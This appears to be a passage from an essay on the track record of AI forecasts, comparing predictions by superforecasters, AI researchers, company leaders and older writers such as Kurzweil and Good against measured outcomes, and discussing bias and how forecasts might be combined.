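Todd scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI specialists did better. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd, who takes the prospect of early AGI seriously, was also too cautious. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet greatly affect economic output or employment.

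Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI that automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected AI to score 88% on a programming benchmark, and it reached 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

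### Older predictions

The best-known writers on both sides also have a record that readers can check:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist before 2001 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s | Passed in a five-minute version |
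| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nanobots will enter the brain by the late 2020s | No such device yet |
| Modis, 2005 | Internet use will level off at about 72% | About 92% in the United States |
| Markram, 2009 | Scientists can simulate a human brain within ten years | Wrong |
| Myers, 2010 | By 2020 nobody will be able to work out all of a protein's functions from its sequence | Right |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Advanced software will first require a scientific understanding of human thought | Wrong for much specialist work |
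| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Machines will never master conversation | Hard to reconcile with current systems |

Most of these writers made better forecasts in the field they knew best, as Myers did with proteins and Kurzweil with computers. Kurzweil moved his forecast for nanobots to the 2030s in his 2024 book. Markram is a clear exception because he misjudged his own science.

The table includes only well-known predictions, so it isn't a fair measure of anyone's overall record. Kurzweil made far more predictions than the others. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions. They rated a little under half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 as false.

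Long before Kurzweil, the historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast. He noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and extended the curve to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His example suggests that computer scientists are not the only people who trust a curve too far.

### Changes of mind

Some people have changed their forecasts because of what AI has done. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry. A specialised machine beat the world champion in 1997. In 2023 he said he had thought machines with human-level intelligence were too far away to worry about, and that recent progress terrified him. Since he had spent decades studying thought, his surprise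 is evidence that the theories he relied on were poor at predicting AI, but it does not show when a singularity will come.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about how AI will do at work that a program can check, but much weaker evidence about surgery or laboratory biology, which his forecast also covers.

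Erdil expects a longer wait, although he has argued that AI could eventually cause explosive growth. In a debate later that month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Both men take explosive change seriously and disagree mainly about timing.

### Bias in both directions

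AI researchers have a reason to overrate their field, especially if they run companies that need investors. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and counts four as failures, including this one and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Hinton knew what neural networks could do with images, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

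The charge that working in AI makes people overrate it does not fit AI researchers as a whole. Their forecast of when AI would solve major mathematical problems was nearly three decades too late, whereas overrating AI should mostly produce forecasts that are too early. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also observed that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's.

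Kurzweil accuses specialists of the opposite bias, that of exaggerating difficulties, and he can point to the biochemists who expected the human genome to take a century. But Markram and the green-technology forecasters were too optimistic about their own fields, so these cases do not show that specialists generally exaggerate difficulties. A specialist who says that something will take decades may be biased, but the evidence for this has to come from the specialist's past forecasts or reasons, not merely from their job title.

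Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely. An investor who believes a company's forecast may pay for the chips that help it come true. Belief can't speed up an experiment that has to last a mouse's lifetime, so this effect is probably stronger for AI development than for medicine.

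### Which questions each group can answer

AI researchers are best placed to say what a system can do now and which methods might improve it. They have often underestimated the pace of progress, so it makes sense to check their forecasts against measured trends. But they have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals change or how a drug behaves in patients. Biologists and physicians know which steps in their work need time and which need only money or better ideas, but they cannot work out from this when AI will be able to do a biologist's reasoning. Economists can calculate how a given level of automation would affect output. Philosophers and historians can find the assumptions behind a forecast, such as how far back its data should go.

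Superforecasters are good at spotting details that specialists miss, as Mayland did with the two-year rule, but they relied too much on the past when AI sped up. AI may soon do this kind of forecasting as well as they do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals' average lead was 0.26 points a question, down from about 20 a year earlier and small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

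Combining forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. This works best when people make different mistakes, because a median can't correct one that nearly everybody shares, as happened with mathematics. For a chain of events such as a singularity, it is also better to ask each group about the step it knows. AI researchers could estimate the chance that machines reach a certain ability by 2030, and biologists could estimate how much faster such machines would make drug trials.
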